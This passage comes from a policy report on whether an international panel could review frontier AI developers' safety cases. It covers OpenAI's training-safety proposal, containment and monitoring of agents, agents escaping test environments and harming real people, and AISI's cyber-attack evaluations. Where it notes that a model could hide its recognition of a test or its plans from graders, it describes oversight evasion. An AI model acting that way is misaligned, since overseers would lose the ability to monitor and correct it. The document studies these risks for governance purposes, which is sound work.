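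The second fault would have directly defeated the claim about scope. The first would have weakened the claim about noticing, because hospital staff would often rely on the agent's own account of its work. A developer could still defend that claim if it kept independent logs and someone read them.

No outsider could have found this fault by reviewing GPT-6 Astra, because it was a regression in the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A reviewer with access to the new model before release could probably have found it, since OpenAI's own tests did. The episode is some evidence in the company's favour, because its tests detected a problem and it gave up a product launch over the results. But those tests could only catch faults common enough to appear in them.

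OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base. If it published scope and honesty test results from before and after that training, along with results on new tests written by outsiders, reviewers would have some of the first good public evidence on whether a developer can correct a fault of this kind.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because each new level of capability makes a model more complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

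The proposal covers technical safeguards, operational guidelines and incident investigations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the safeguards in detail. To improve models' conduct, developers would penalise models that exploit flaws in a test and remove training tasks that reward cheating. They would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work could not proceed. The automatic graders used in training would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training would not teach it to hide its plans.

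To test containment, developers would repeatedly attack their own barriers with versions of the model saved during the run. They would also store agents' records where nobody can alter them. A monitoring system would look for misaligned actions as they happen and, if it found one, alert a person on call and pause the run.

These measures address most of what went wrong in July. They would give a reviewer evidence on scope, noticing and stopping, and the investigations could supply some on correction. But a developer that adopted every measure would still have to argue that together they make the risk acceptable. For example, if the developer measures test recognition by reading what the model writes, a model that recognises a test without writing that it has will pass the threshold. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by employees or customers.

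The people who judge these documents would work for OpenAI or sit on its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's November account of its safety process names the same advisory group and committee. Raj reports that by then the company required an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents. Because every such job needs one, these safety cases are probably much shorter than those outside reviewers have in mind, and OpenAI's embedded evaluators have no power to reject them.

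In early December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide rule that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The first such test would focus on monitorability. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the rule and what role governments might play.

The levels would be based largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A developer would therefore take the measurements that determine whether it has to prove that its system is controllable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan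 to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. It could at least agree on how to measure, but it would belong to the companies it set standards for.

The blogger thezvi doubts whether the September proposal would be enough but thinks that carrying it out fully would be a huge improvement. That seems fair, because if a developer must write down its argument before continuing a run, its staff have something definite to challenge and outsiders have a record to compare with what happened later.

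### Whether a panel could endorse a controllability case

Some people hold that no panel could now endorse a controllability case for the most capable systems. The UN Panel's July report supports this view. It found that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will not escape their test environments, and that researchers who studied the July breach do not expect better security alone to prevent another.

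OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, good test results would not be enough to support a case that such a system is controllable.

Others reply that a safety case does not need a guarantee, and can make a claim narrow enough to check. The UN Panel's finding means that a developer cannot simply cite an established method, but the developer can still offer evidence about a particular setting. The hospital's developer might claim only that, for the next three months, this version of the agent will work on a copy of the booking software, on a machine with no outside connection, and that staff will notice within an hour if it reaches another computer. Reviewers could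 attack the barrier, stage breaches to see whether staff notice, and time a shutdown. For much the same reason, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

The developer of the July agents also believed their environment was isolated, so a reviewer should not accept a claim of isolation without trying to break it. The attackers need to be at least as capable as the agent inside, and the strongest model available for the attack may be the one under review. Narrow claims are also easiest to support where the agent is least useful. IT之家 reports that when OpenAI's employees use a model for everyday work, it can reach much more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, for which the evidence is weakest.

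Based on the evidence available in 2026, a panel with full access could reasonably support a narrow claim that a confined agent is controllable. It could not support a general claim about a highly capable agent with open internet access, and should report that no adequate method exists for establishing one.

A developer could make a stronger case that its system is controllable if tests were shown to predict behaviour in ordinary use. Before a release, the developer and an outside team could publish a forecast of how often the agent will act outside its scope in its first million jobs, and what share of those actions staff will notice. The outside team would plant harmless out-of-scope actions among the real jobs to estimate how many the staff miss. After six months they would compare the results with the forecast, then repeat the exercise with the next two or three models. If the forecasts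 held up as the models became more capable, panels would have a reason to support broader claims. If agents left their scope more often in use than in tests, or staff caught fewer planted actions with each new model, panels should accept only narrower claims.

Testers can plant only departures that somebody has thought of, so a claim about a model's intentions needs a different test. One team could train several models, give some of them a hidden aim, and ask a second team to identify which ones. If the second team did no better than chance on models as capable as those developers are releasing, a panel should not endorse any safety case that depends on a model's good intentions.

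## How a panel could obtain evidence from national AI institutes

To find out whether a model can break into a network, evaluators need the model itself, often before its release. They also need specialist staff, a lot of computing power, and premises where a test cannot leak secrets or do damage. No scientific panel has all of these, but a few national AI institutes do, so a panel would probably have to get much of its evidence about a particular model from the institutes.

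### What the institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Greek news site Reporter.gr puts its yearly budget at about £66 million. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest in any state-backed AI body. By then AISI had studied the abilities of more than 30 advanced systems, including in hacking, chemistry and biology.

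AISI has also worked on safety cases. Several of its researchers co-wrote the template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. But the institute mostly publishes test results and research on methods, so a panel would still have to work out what the results mean for a developer's argument.

Even a well-equipped institute can lose control of a test. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating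 dangerous capabilities* (2026). A panel that set up its own laboratory would face the same dangers with much less experience.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is closest to most of the leading developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release, though Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Singapore's institute specialises in testing across languages and has led that work with help from Japan's institute. The EU's AI Office also runs tests and, unlike the others, can use its enforcement powers to demand documents and access. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several universities and research institutes.

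### Whether institutes get the same result

The institutes' international network began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the UK's technology department (DSIT). The new name better describes the network's work, which is mostly about how to measure what models do, while the old one suggested a body that judges whether models are safe.

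The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same school arithmetic problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points. When the teams exchanged code and logs, they found they had extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

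On a reading test, the American team recorded a score of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The scores differed because the American team let the model reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two kept their instructions basic. None of the teams had made a mistake. The highest score matters most for a safety case that claims a model can't do something.

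The second exercise, in February 2025, provides less evidence about agreement. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages on its own platform, so there was little to compare the results with.

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the British, Australian and EU bodies ran two open models on the same hacking tasks. They first made sure that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings. One model did worse as the testers made its output more random, while the other's performance hardly changed. Software faults affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, and AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says these faults may have made the models look less capable than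 they were. In a separate set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, AI systems acting as judges disagreed with human annotators about a quarter of the time. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), explains that the members were studying test methods more than the models.

Institutes can therefore get closely matching results if they agree on the settings and compare logs. But the best public evidence of this is a test of school arithmetic on a model that all three institutes could download. The exercises do not show that two institutes would agree about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guide to good practice in 2026, and the guide covers how to make evaluations comparable. A panel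 could ask institutes to follow the guide whenever they send it results.

### Five ways to work with an institute

A panel could work with institutes more or less closely, and what it could say in public would depend on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the panel would get | What it could say in public |
|---|---|---|
| It reads published results | Reports that anyone can read | Its own view of the results, with reasons that readers can check |
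| Institutes brief it in confidence | An account of unpublished tests | That a briefing took place, and whether it affected a general finding |
| It asks for particular tests | Answers to its own questions | The question, the method and the result, or that the institute declined |
| Staff move between them on secondment | First-hand knowledge of how the institute ran a test | Whether its own staff saw the full records and found them sound |
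| Two or more institutes repeat a test | Separate results for the same version of a model | Whether the results agree, and what explains any difference |

The UN Panel could read published results and comment on them under its present mandate, but it would see only what institutes choose to publish. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members agree that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but have not settled what evaluators should share. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as test questions about weapons or ways round a model's safeguards. Reviewers often need those details to judge whether a test was hard enough.

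National AI institutes could brief the panel confidentially on unreleased models and failed experiments. Readers could not check a conclusion based on a confidential briefing, so the panel would do better to use the briefings to decide what to investigate, and to publish the date and subject of each briefing.

An institute might not readily brief a panel. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of Britain's House of Commons complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away. An international panel has less influence over AISI than a British parliamentary committee does, so it should get a written agreement on how often the institute will brief it and how quickly it will answer questions.

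The institute may also need the developer's permission to share evidence. Developers give AISI early access voluntarily, and one might stop if its test results went to 40 panel members from many countries. A workable agreement would therefore include the developer. The agreement could let three or four named members read the files in a secure room at the institute without taking copies. The developer could remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but the panel would be free to report how much was missing and whether the gaps affected its finding.

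The panel would get more relevant evidence if it could ask for particular tests. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. Suppose a developer's safety case relies on its model's low score on a hacking test. The panel might ask an institute to repeat the test with better tools, after stating how much the score would have to rise to undermine the claim. The panel should publish its request when it makes it, so that the institute cannot withhold an unfavourable result unnoticed. If the institute published the result as its own research, even the UN Panel could analyse it without commissioning research.

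A panel could use secondments to learn things that do not appear in reports. Someone who works in the testing team for six months will see abandoned runs and know which software often breaks. But a person on loan from an institute may be reluctant to criticise it, and may have to keep its confidential information from other panel members. No one should review tests that they helped to run.

The panel would get its strongest evidence from repeated tests by different institutes. The developer should give the model directly to each institute. Each institute should write down its method in advance and send its results to the panel before seeing any other institute's results. In the 2024 exercise, the institutes agreed only after studying one another's work, which helped them find errors but meant that the corrected scores were no longer independent. A panel should publish both the first and corrected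 scores, because the gap between them shows how far to trust an institute that tests alone.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show how much a panel could conclude from one institute's figures. One test, The Last Ones, requires a model to take control of a simulated company network through a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

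Three successes showed that the April version could carry out the whole attack under these conditions, so a developer could no longer claim that this version lacked the ability. But ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10.

These ranges overlap so much that the two results alone cannot show that the newer version was better. A random division of the nine successes between two sets of ten attempts would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. There is other evidence of improvement, however, because the newer version finished a second test, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version never finished it.

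Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a panel's announcement in April that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have been correct at the time but would not have held for the other version a month later. AISI also quickly revised its estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities were doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

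The exact success rate matters less to an inability argument when an attacker can try repeatedly. Even if the April version succeeded only 7% of the time, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. Defenders might notice the early failures in a real attack, whereas The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and performance was still improving at that limit.

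A panel could fairly have concluded from the April test that this version could, at least sometimes, take over a small, weakly defended network once it had access. The test did not show how the model would perform against a well-defended network. AISI drew much the same conclusion.

By December AISI had stronger evidence about a harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

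The scores leave little doubt that these two models could usually solve this test, but the test had faults. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature, and nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

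More runs on the same network would have repeated the router error every time, but a second institute that built its own network would probably not have made the same mistake. A panel should therefore sometimes ask for a different test of the same ability, as well as an exact repeat.

### The report secretariat in London

The International AI Safety Report already has its secretariat at a national institute, AISI, so its writers have ready access to people who test models and can warn them when a claim is out of date. The secretariat also gives a group of busy academics a permanent staff, which may have helped the Report add its Key Updates.

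There is no public sign that the writers have received confidential test results through this arrangement. It shows that an institute can support an international assessment without passing on developers' secrets, but not yet whether an institute would share evidence that a developer wanted to keep private.

The British government employs both the staff who help to produce the Report and the staff who carry out some of the most important tests it might discuss. The secretariat could therefore favour AISI's work without meaning to, because its staff know that work best. The Report's international advisory panel provides some protection against this. Readers can also check for this in the next edition. If it covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, it should cover AISI's own August incident in the same way.

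A panel that copied the arrangement could reduce the risk by borrowing staff from several institutes and asking an outsider to review any passage about the host. Using several institutes would also make the panel less dependent on one country's access to models, which turned out to be fragile in AISI's case.

### The American block

The US government restricted foreign access to American models twice in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls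 on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that regulators and officials need information about what such models can do.

ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it, the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

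Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the report. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Unlike the June restriction, this seems to have been a request, not a legal order.

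The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the policy, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The known effect on AISI's work was limited. AISI is publicly known to have missed only one model, Mythos 5.1, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* named three models launched on 22 September that the White House's request might have affected, but could not confirm that AISI had missed them. It is also unclear whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, because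 nobody has published the request's date.

Even so, a panel that relied on AISI for evidence about Mythos 5.1 would have had none in September. Narayan acknowledged that this could happen again, saying that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A panel could prepare by making agreements with several institutes, including the American one, which would have been the most likely to have access that month. It could also publish a list of major models showing which institutes had tested each one, which version and when. If the entry for a new model were blank, governments would know that no institute had checked the developer's claims, whatever the reason.

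### States without institutes, and rivals' evidence

Most states have no institute that could join the network, and membership does not guarantee much control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the published role of every member in the three joint exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. The same is true of Canada, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

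This division of work can affect the quality of the evidence. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Native speakers were the most likely to notice the errors but had little say over the scoring tools. No Indian institution belonged to the network. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

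A panel could apply the same idea to requests. If Tanzania, which is not a member, wanted to know whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Kiswahili, its own experts should help design the test and check a sample of the answers. The panel could then publish a finding that Tanzanian officials had reason to trust. It should not rely on automated scores alone to tell them that the safeguards work.

Evidence from rival states is harder to obtain. China does not belong to the network, and neither Chinese nor American developers are likely to let the other country's institute test an unreleased model. Open models are an exception because anyone can download them. AISI runs them through the same simulated attacks as closed models. In its internal tests in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, though the gap was smaller in a later comparison. A panel can therefore get independent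 evidence about an open Chinese model without Beijing's permission, but only after the model is released.

To obtain evidence about closed models, a panel could first ask a Chinese institute and a member of the network to test the same open model and submit their results separately. If the results agreed, the panel would know that both could carry out the test properly. Each institute could then use that test on its own country's closed models.

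The panel would still not know whether either institute was reporting honestly about a company its government wanted to protect, so it should state who checked each result. A finding from the institute in the company's home country is stronger if an ally's institute replicates it, and stronger still if a rival's does, because a rival has a strong incentive to look for dangers the first institute missed. But a rival may also exaggerate, so the panel should see the test logs before publishing any damaging result it reports.

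## Independence, staff and time

National AI institutes could supply a panel with evidence, but the panel would still have to judge it. Governments set up the existing panels to summarise research, and chose rules on membership, money and deadlines to suit that work. Those rules would come under much more strain if a finding could stop one company from launching a product.

### Choosing the 40 members

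More than 2,600 people applied for the UN Panel's 40 seats. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then proposed one candidate for each seat. The General Assembly appointed them for terms ending on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

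The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. He had to consider governments' nominations, could not choose UN employees, and could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same employer. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the maximum allowed.

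These criteria suit a survey of how AI is affecting the world. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres told reporters that the members' fields included public health, childhood development and human rights as well as machine learning and cybersecurity. But the members were not chosen for their ability to find the weak step in a developer's argument, though a few might be good at it. For most cases, the Panel would have to recruit a separate review team, with its own members only overseeing the work.

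### Members' interests

Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it does not specify when a member must step aside. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But a member who works for a developer could keep that promise and still lose money or a promotion if the Panel found against the company.

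Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, some of which, he said, face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Such members contribute knowledge to a general survey that academics may lack, but in a review of one AI company's safety case they might be judging their own employer, or a competitor whose delayed launch would benefit their employer.

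Under the European Union's stricter regulation (2025), members of the EU panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must declare relevant interests, including those of close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. Morse and colleagues wanted a similar rule for the UN's main expert committee. They would have excluded anyone who works for a government or a private company, or earns significant consulting income from one, but would have admitted former employees.

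A panel reviewing safety cases should adopt something close to the EU rule, even though this would exclude some of the people who know the technology best. Industry experts could still explain a technique to the reviewers without voting on the finding.

Ties to evaluators can also compromise an adviser's independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research among its contributors. Her experience is useful for a survey of research, but Apollo now assesses OpenAI's models by agreement with the company, so she should not help judge an OpenAI safety case that relies on Apollo's findings.

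Strong opinions are harder to deal with than conflicts of interest arising from a person's job. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. He also signed the October letter calling for immediate containment of models with hacking abilities. A developer could reasonably ask whether he would read its case with an open mind, even though signing the letter isn't a financial conflict. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. A panel that excluded everyone with a public opinion would lose many of the people who have thought hardest about the subject. The panel would do better to pick a team whose members disagree and to publish their past statements.

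### Who pays

The General Assembly asked Guterres to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions that the public can see. At the press conference where he announced his nominees, a journalist told him there were no resources and that the UN was talking about running out of money in July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt funding could be found.

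In its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that the report does not give the amounts or conditions of these donors' support, or declarations of members' interests. They say these omissions are not evidence that donors control the Panel. The article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel, and that Tech Policy Press has received Omidyar money.

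According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The database would be better for safety cases, because outsiders could check for conflicts before a review began. Tucker and colleagues also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect a government's money with a particular report. This separation would matter more if the Panel judged companies, since a donor government might back a domestic competitor of the developer under review.

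The critics also want to separate the Panel's scientific work from the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted to give that office the secretariat, yet the office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat. The Panel's work already has some protection because the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

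### Rigour and legitimacy

Governments readily agreed to protect the Panel from big technology companies, but disagreed about protecting it from government influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke recalls that the bloc of developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a loose link that would let governments guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

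In his view, a panel loses scientific credibility if governments interfere too much, but if they have no involvement, it lacks political legitimacy and they may ignore it. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity give governments defined tasks, such as helping to choose the questions and approving the summaries, and leave the assessment of evidence to experts. Involving governments in this way slows the process. A climate cycle takes six to seven years and a biodiversity cycle about three. The UN Panel has no assembly of governments above it, so its chairs have to work out most of its procedures themselves.

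Morse and colleagues proposed a faster compromise. Any state on their council of 40 could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds vote. They argued that some indirect political influence would make countries more likely to treat the work as relevant.

This might work for a general report. But if the council had the same power over a review of one safety case, 27 governments could rewrite a finding about a single company, and nobody could then treat it as a scientific opinion. The footnotes would suit such a review better, because a developer's home government could publish its objection beside the finding without changing the finding.

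Governments could give their input earlier, by approving the rules on which models the panel reviews, who may serve and what each grade of finding means. If they did this before knowing whose case would come first, they would be less tempted to favour a particular company. The United States might still refuse, since it voted against another panel that has no power to review anyone.

### The criticism of the *Preliminary Report*

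Tucker and colleagues criticize the *Preliminary Report* for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus", although the Panel's job includes documenting disagreement. They expect 40 experts from different fields and regions to disagree, and want readers to see where.

The critics are partly right. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its disclaimer that the report represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The critics shorten this to a claim that no member endorses every point, which the Panel did not make. The report also describes several conflicts in the research. It contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young Americans in AI-exposed jobs with Danish data showing almost no effect. It explains that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because economists make different assumptions, and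 notes that experts dispute how far AI interfered in recent elections.

But these are disagreements among other researchers. The disclaimer does not specify which members doubted which findings, or why, so a government cannot tell whether they doubted a minor point or the warning about losing control of AI agents.

Second, the critics charge that the report warns about companies assessing themselves but then relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them. They mention benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. "Developer-produced" seems too strong for some of this evidence. The report takes its headline scores from Scale AI and Epoch AI, and its references on task length include work by METR, which depends on developers for access but accepts no payment for its evaluations.

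Still, the Panel could have been clearer about how far to trust the test scores it cites. It reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On the next page it warns that models may have memorised test answers, but it does not estimate how much of the rise this might explain.

A survey of advanced AI can hardly avoid relying on developers' evidence, and a review of one safety case would depend on it even more. Reviewers could label each piece of evidence to show whether the developer produced it alone, an outsider checked it, or an outsider produced it. Readers would then know to be careful about any crucial step supported only by evidence the developer produced alone.

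### Recording dissent about one model

The International AI Safety Report, which can record dissenting views, has clearer rules on disagreement than the UN Panel. According to the UK government, the report's principles call for it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree and to present the debate objectively. Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN Panel claims the same discretion over its report. Tucker and colleagues found no explanation of how the UN Panel decides what to write when its members disagree, and asked it to publish one.

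Morse and colleagues suggested that reports include every credible position, which would make them easier to agree on and show readers how uncertain the science is. In a safety case review, this could let reviewers avoid judging whether the case is sound. A developer can usually find a credible expert to defend its safety case, so reviewers should also say which position they accept.

A statement of broad agreement would be even less useful. Suppose six reviewers examine the five-step argument that a model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. All six accept four of the steps, but two think the test tasks do not predict success in a real attack. If those two are right, the whole argument fails despite the agreement on the other four steps. The finding should therefore show how the reviewers divided on each step, the reasons on both sides and how confident they were.

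Naming dissenters lets readers check whether a reviewer's interests might explain the vote, but it also exposes the reviewer to pressure from a company or government. The panel could publish everyone's name and interests but keep individual votes anonymous, although people might guess who dissented in a team of six.

### A seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, finds that the lead on its capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026 and plans the next for May 2027. At the rate Epoch found, the lead would change about six times between the two reports.

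The index is only a rough guide to how many reviews a panel would need. Developers release many models that never take the lead, and some of these could also be dangerous. But people keep using a model after a better one appears, so a late finding can still be useful.

Delay matters most if the developer must wait for the finding before releasing the model. A four-week wait would use up more than half of a typical seven-week lead if its rivals did not wait too. Developers would strongly resist this. A panel could shorten the wait by examining the general argument and the test plan during training, leaving only the final results to review at the end.

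The UN Panel has shown that it can work fast. It prepared the *Preliminary Report* in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its thematic briefs can appear sooner than annual reports, but Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny. A safety-case review would have to be as quick as a brief but more thorough, because the company concerned would challenge any mistake.

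Members with other jobs could hardly keep up that pace all year. Morse and colleagues expected that some experts might leave after a short time because of the workload, so they wanted an established institution to support each working group and preserve what earlier members had learned.

### How many reviewers

Suppose a panel reviews 12 safety cases a year and each takes six people four weeks:

12 × 6 × 4 = 288 person-weeks

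If a full-time reviewer has 44 working weeks a year, the panel needs about 6.5 full-time posts (288 ÷ 44). Real assessments suggest the number could be much lower or higher.

| Basis for the estimate | People | Weeks | Posts for 12 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Average length of four METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, assuming a team of six | 6 | 8 | 13 |
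| Apollo's assignment at OpenAI | 6 | 17 | 28 |

The third estimate may be too high, because METR's reviews took 3 to 11 calendar weeks and its staff may have had other work during that time. The others could be too low for a full safety case, because the summer pilot mainly covered monitoring and security, and Apollo complained that its assignment covered only part of one model's training. None of the figures includes management, translation or legal advice.

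An average also doesn't account for several cases arriving together. With 6.5 posts, the panel would have one team of six working almost continuously. If three developers submitted cases in the same week, the team would start on the third after eight weeks and reach a finding after twelve. The panel would need 18 reviewers to handle all three at once, and many of them would have little to do in quieter months. The same six people also could not be experts in hacking, biology and the control of AI agents.

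The UN Panel has no such team. Its *Preliminary Report* lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, three help with editing and drafting, and the rest handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. None of these jobs involves testing a model. If the 40 members did the 288 person-weeks of work themselves, each would spend about seven weeks a year on it, on top of their own job and the annual report.

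### Reducing the workload

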